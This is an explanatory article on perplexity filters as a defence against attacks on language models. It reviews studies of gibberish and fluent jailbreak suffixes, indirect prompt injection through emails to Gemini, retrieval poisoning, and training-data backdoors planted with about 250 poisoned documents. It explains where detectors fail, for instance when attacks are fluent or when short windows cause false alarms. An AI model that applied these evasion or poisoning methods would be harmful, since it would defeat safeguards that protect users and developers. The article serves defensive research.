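perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

Dividing by n keeps long texts from scoring high just because they are long. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, the same uncertainty as rolling a fair 20-sided die for each token. Predictable text scores low, and the filter rejects text that scores above a threshold.

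The averaging also lets a strange passage hide in a long text. Suppose a prompt contains 20 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 0.00001, and the rest is ordinary text with a perplexity of 20:

| Ordinary tokens | Gibberish tokens | Perplexity of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 20 | about 1,400 |
| 180 | 20 | about 47 |

A threshold of 1,000 would block the 40-token prompt but not the 200-token one, even though both contain the same gibberish. Many filters therefore cut the text into windows of 10 or 20 tokens and use the highest window score. With 10-token windows, at least one window falls entirely inside the gibberish and scores 100,000, however much ordinary text surrounds it.

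Short windows also give harmless text more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless window had an independent 0.5% chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt with 20 such windows would trigger at least one false alarm almost 10% of the time.

### The first tests

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published a method that automatically searches for a string of tokens that makes a chatbot answer a forbidden request when added to the end of it. Prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse are called jailbreaks. The strings looked like gibberish, so screening prompts for high perplexity was an obvious defence.

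Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 attack prompts with added suffixes and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023). Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. A perplexity threshold alone was a poor filter, because some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of those harmless prompts were very short, while the attacks were fairly long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length.

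The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set. Judging from the overall scores, it raised at most one or two false alarms on roughly 26,000 harmless prompts, though those prompts came from the same seven collections as the training prompts. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which scored like ordinary text.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of filter on five chat models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The whole-prompt filter missed about 1% of the attacks on one model and almost none on the others, while the filter with 10-token windows missed none. On a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% on average. The windowed filter flagged 8.9% on average, ranging from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. The researchers called it untenable to drop about one harmless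 request in ten, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead.

Jain and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that searched for suffixes with low perplexity. It almost always got past the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% of its prompts got past the windowed filter, and by then adding the suffix worked no better than leaving it out. With images, an attacker can usually fool the classifier and the detector at the same time. Text is harder to optimise because tokens are discrete, and they left open whether better search methods would remove this advantage for the defender.

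### Harmless text that scores high, and odd text that scores low

One typing error can be enough for a false alarm. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexity of three short sentences:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

The misspelt sentence means the same as the first, but its perplexity is above about 1,000, the threshold that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas when they used perplexity alone. They also found high perplexity in program code, mathematical expressions, irregular symbols and non-English words.

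Likelihood screening has trouble with languages other than English partly because of the scoring model. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to recognise machine-written text, reports that GPT-2 gives weaker and less stable estimates outside English. A threshold tuned on English prompts could therefore reject an ordinary question in Somali. A multilingual model should help, but the operator would have to set a new threshold, because perplexities from different language models aren't comparable, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out.

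Repetitive text, by contrast, can have low perplexity even when it is abnormal. Some of the prompts that Alon and Kamfonas generated still ended in the search method's starting string of 20 exclamation marks, and these had perplexities below 18. After a few repeats, the next exclamation mark is easy to predict, much as the next pixel is in the flat-coloured images to which image models gave high likelihoods. A filter that rejects only high-perplexity text will accept a page of one sentence repeated a thousand times.

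### Fluent attacks and the classifiers that replaced the filter

Attacks written in fluent language remove the signal, because they contain no improbable string for the filter to find.

Google DeepMind measured the difference on its own models in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). In the attacks, a stranger's email contains instructions to the AI assistant that reads it, such as an order to send the user's passport number to the attacker. One attack method produced gibberish and two produced readable text. The table shows the share of malicious emails each detector caught, first for Gemini 1.5 Flash and then for the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. ShieldGemma is a Google language model for content moderation. In the last row, Gemini itself judged whether the material contained an injected instruction.

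| Detector | Gibberish | Readable, first method | Readable, second method | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 75%, 69% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 1% |
| ShieldGemma | 71%, 96% | 64%, 98% | 89%, 96% | 82%, 31% |
| Gemini's own check | 69%, 100% | 65%, 100% | 88%, 99% | 0%, 2% |

The perplexity filter worked best with windows of 20 tokens, catching 90% of the gibberish with 1% false alarms in the test that compared window lengths. Shi and colleagues warn that emails containing code, web addresses or mathematics could cause more false alarms.

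ShieldGemma wrongly flagged 82% of the harmless emails. This may well be because those emails were spam and ShieldGemma was trained to detect objectionable content. In a separate test with a smaller model and genuine emails, ShieldGemma raised no false alarms. Shi and colleagues recommend training a classifier specifically on injected instructions.

None of the attacks in the table was designed to beat the detectors. When Shi and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.0, the strongest defence they compared was a classifier that checks whether the action the assistant is about to take fits the user's request. If the user asked for a summary and the assistant is about to send an email, the classifier flags it. The classifier isn't given the suspicious email, so an attacker can influence its input only through the proposed action, which makes it difficult to hide instructions from it. It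 can miss an attack that resembles the request, for example when a user asks the assistant to forward work emails and the attacker changes the address.

Another option is to check the model's answer. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) tested this with Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, on the responses of 13 chat models. It reports that the success rates of three jailbreak methods fell from 54–77% to 6–18%. It also found perplexity filters insufficient against suffixes that read like normal instructions.

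*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), the newest audit of perplexity filtering, tested 100 fluent jailbreaks that were already circulating publicly on six open-weight models. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records. Those records come from at most 100 different prompts, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests, but the filter missed them even though the attackers hadn't tried to evade it.

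Assistants that look up documents before answering face the same problem. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured the perplexity of documents written to spoil an assistant's answers. In one collection of questions, these documents averaged 12.2, compared with 29.0 for genuine ones. In a financial collection, the harmful documents were again more fluent, so a filter that rejected high perplexity missed all of them. Rejecting low perplexity instead would have penalised the most reliable genuine passages.

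Some defences still use perplexity as one component among several. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) splits each retrieved text in two and flags it if the halves differ too much in perplexity, on the assumption that poisoned text is uneven. It also checks the higher of the two scores, because the difference can be small when both halves are gibberish. These checks take little compute and can catch clumsy attacks, but other components have to catch the fluent ones.

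### Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

Training documents come mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that the percentage of poisoned data is the wrong measure of the danger. Researchers had previously used this measure, which suggested that larger models were safer, since 0.1% of a larger dataset is more text than most attackers could place.

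Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained larger models on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained every configuration three times, for 72 models in total.

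Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of a genuine one, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary. The aim was to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

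The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, and that model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The attack is weak in other respects. A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance, but an attacker would probably prefer something less obvious. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor in the same study, and the researchers report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They note that other studies, with larger models, have found backdoors that do.

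### Would a perplexity filter have caught them?

Likelihood screening would probably catch these documents. If tokens are drawn at random from about 200,000, a model can do no better than give each a probability of 1 in 200,000, so its perplexity on such text can't average below about 200,000. Even the most diluted document, with roughly 250 ordinary tokens and 400 random ones, would have an overall perplexity of about 5,800, so there would be no need to score it in windows.

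That calculation assumes the filter splits text into the same tokens as the attacker's tokenizer. The models in the study seem to have split it more finely, since the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Smaller pieces are easier to guess, so the lower limit for the gibberish then drops to roughly 160. A model trained on ordinary text should give the gibberish a score far above that limit, but this is only an expectation. Souly and colleagues leave the filtering of training data to future work.

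A perplexity filter would also help only if developers used it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers typically clean a web-scale dataset: they extract the main text of each page, identify its language, apply rules of thumb about quality, and remove near-duplicates. Some newer pipelines add a learned quality classifier. These steps don't include perplexity filtering, although the rules or the classifier might remove random tokens anyway.

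### Poison that reads normally

Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples when the poisoned text was fluent. In one experiment, they continued training an existing model with documents that switched from English to German after the trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

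Most of this text is ordinary German or an ordinary answer, so its overall perplexity is weak evidence of poisoning. The trigger consisted of three Latin-looking words, which might be flagged if perplexity were measured over a short window. But that test would also flag many drug names and surnames, and an attacker could choose a common phrase instead.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the worked reasoning that some models train on, then tested whether a perplexity filter could separate 100 poisoned samples from 100 clean ones. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned samples also removed 18% of the clean ones, so filtering at that threshold would have slightly raised the proportion of poisoned samples in the dataset.

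*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of anomalous text and a language model that rated the quality of each example. The dataset had 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 harmless ones, and each anomaly detector flagged the most suspicious 2%. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, while picking 2% at random would have found about two.

A language model that checks the meaning of training examples can detect poison better than perplexity does when the content is visibly wrong. It has very little to detect when hidden traits pass between models through harmless-looking data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) builds poison of this kind that has already been filtered with an AI judge and about 100 search patterns per target.

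Some deliberately bad text is already reaching training data. Zhang and colleagues studied tools that opponents of AI run on their websites. One, Poison Fountain, feeds web crawlers readable text and code with deliberate mistakes. Of its code samples, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public pipeline for cleaning code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Other tools trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Only 16.4% of that output passed cleaning, but a trivial punctuation change raised the figure to 91.9%.

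Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets, and one page in FineWeb, a dataset that has already been cleaned. The tools spread errors and filler rather than a shared trigger, so the 250-document result doesn't apply to them. An attacker with a trigger could publish pages in the same way.
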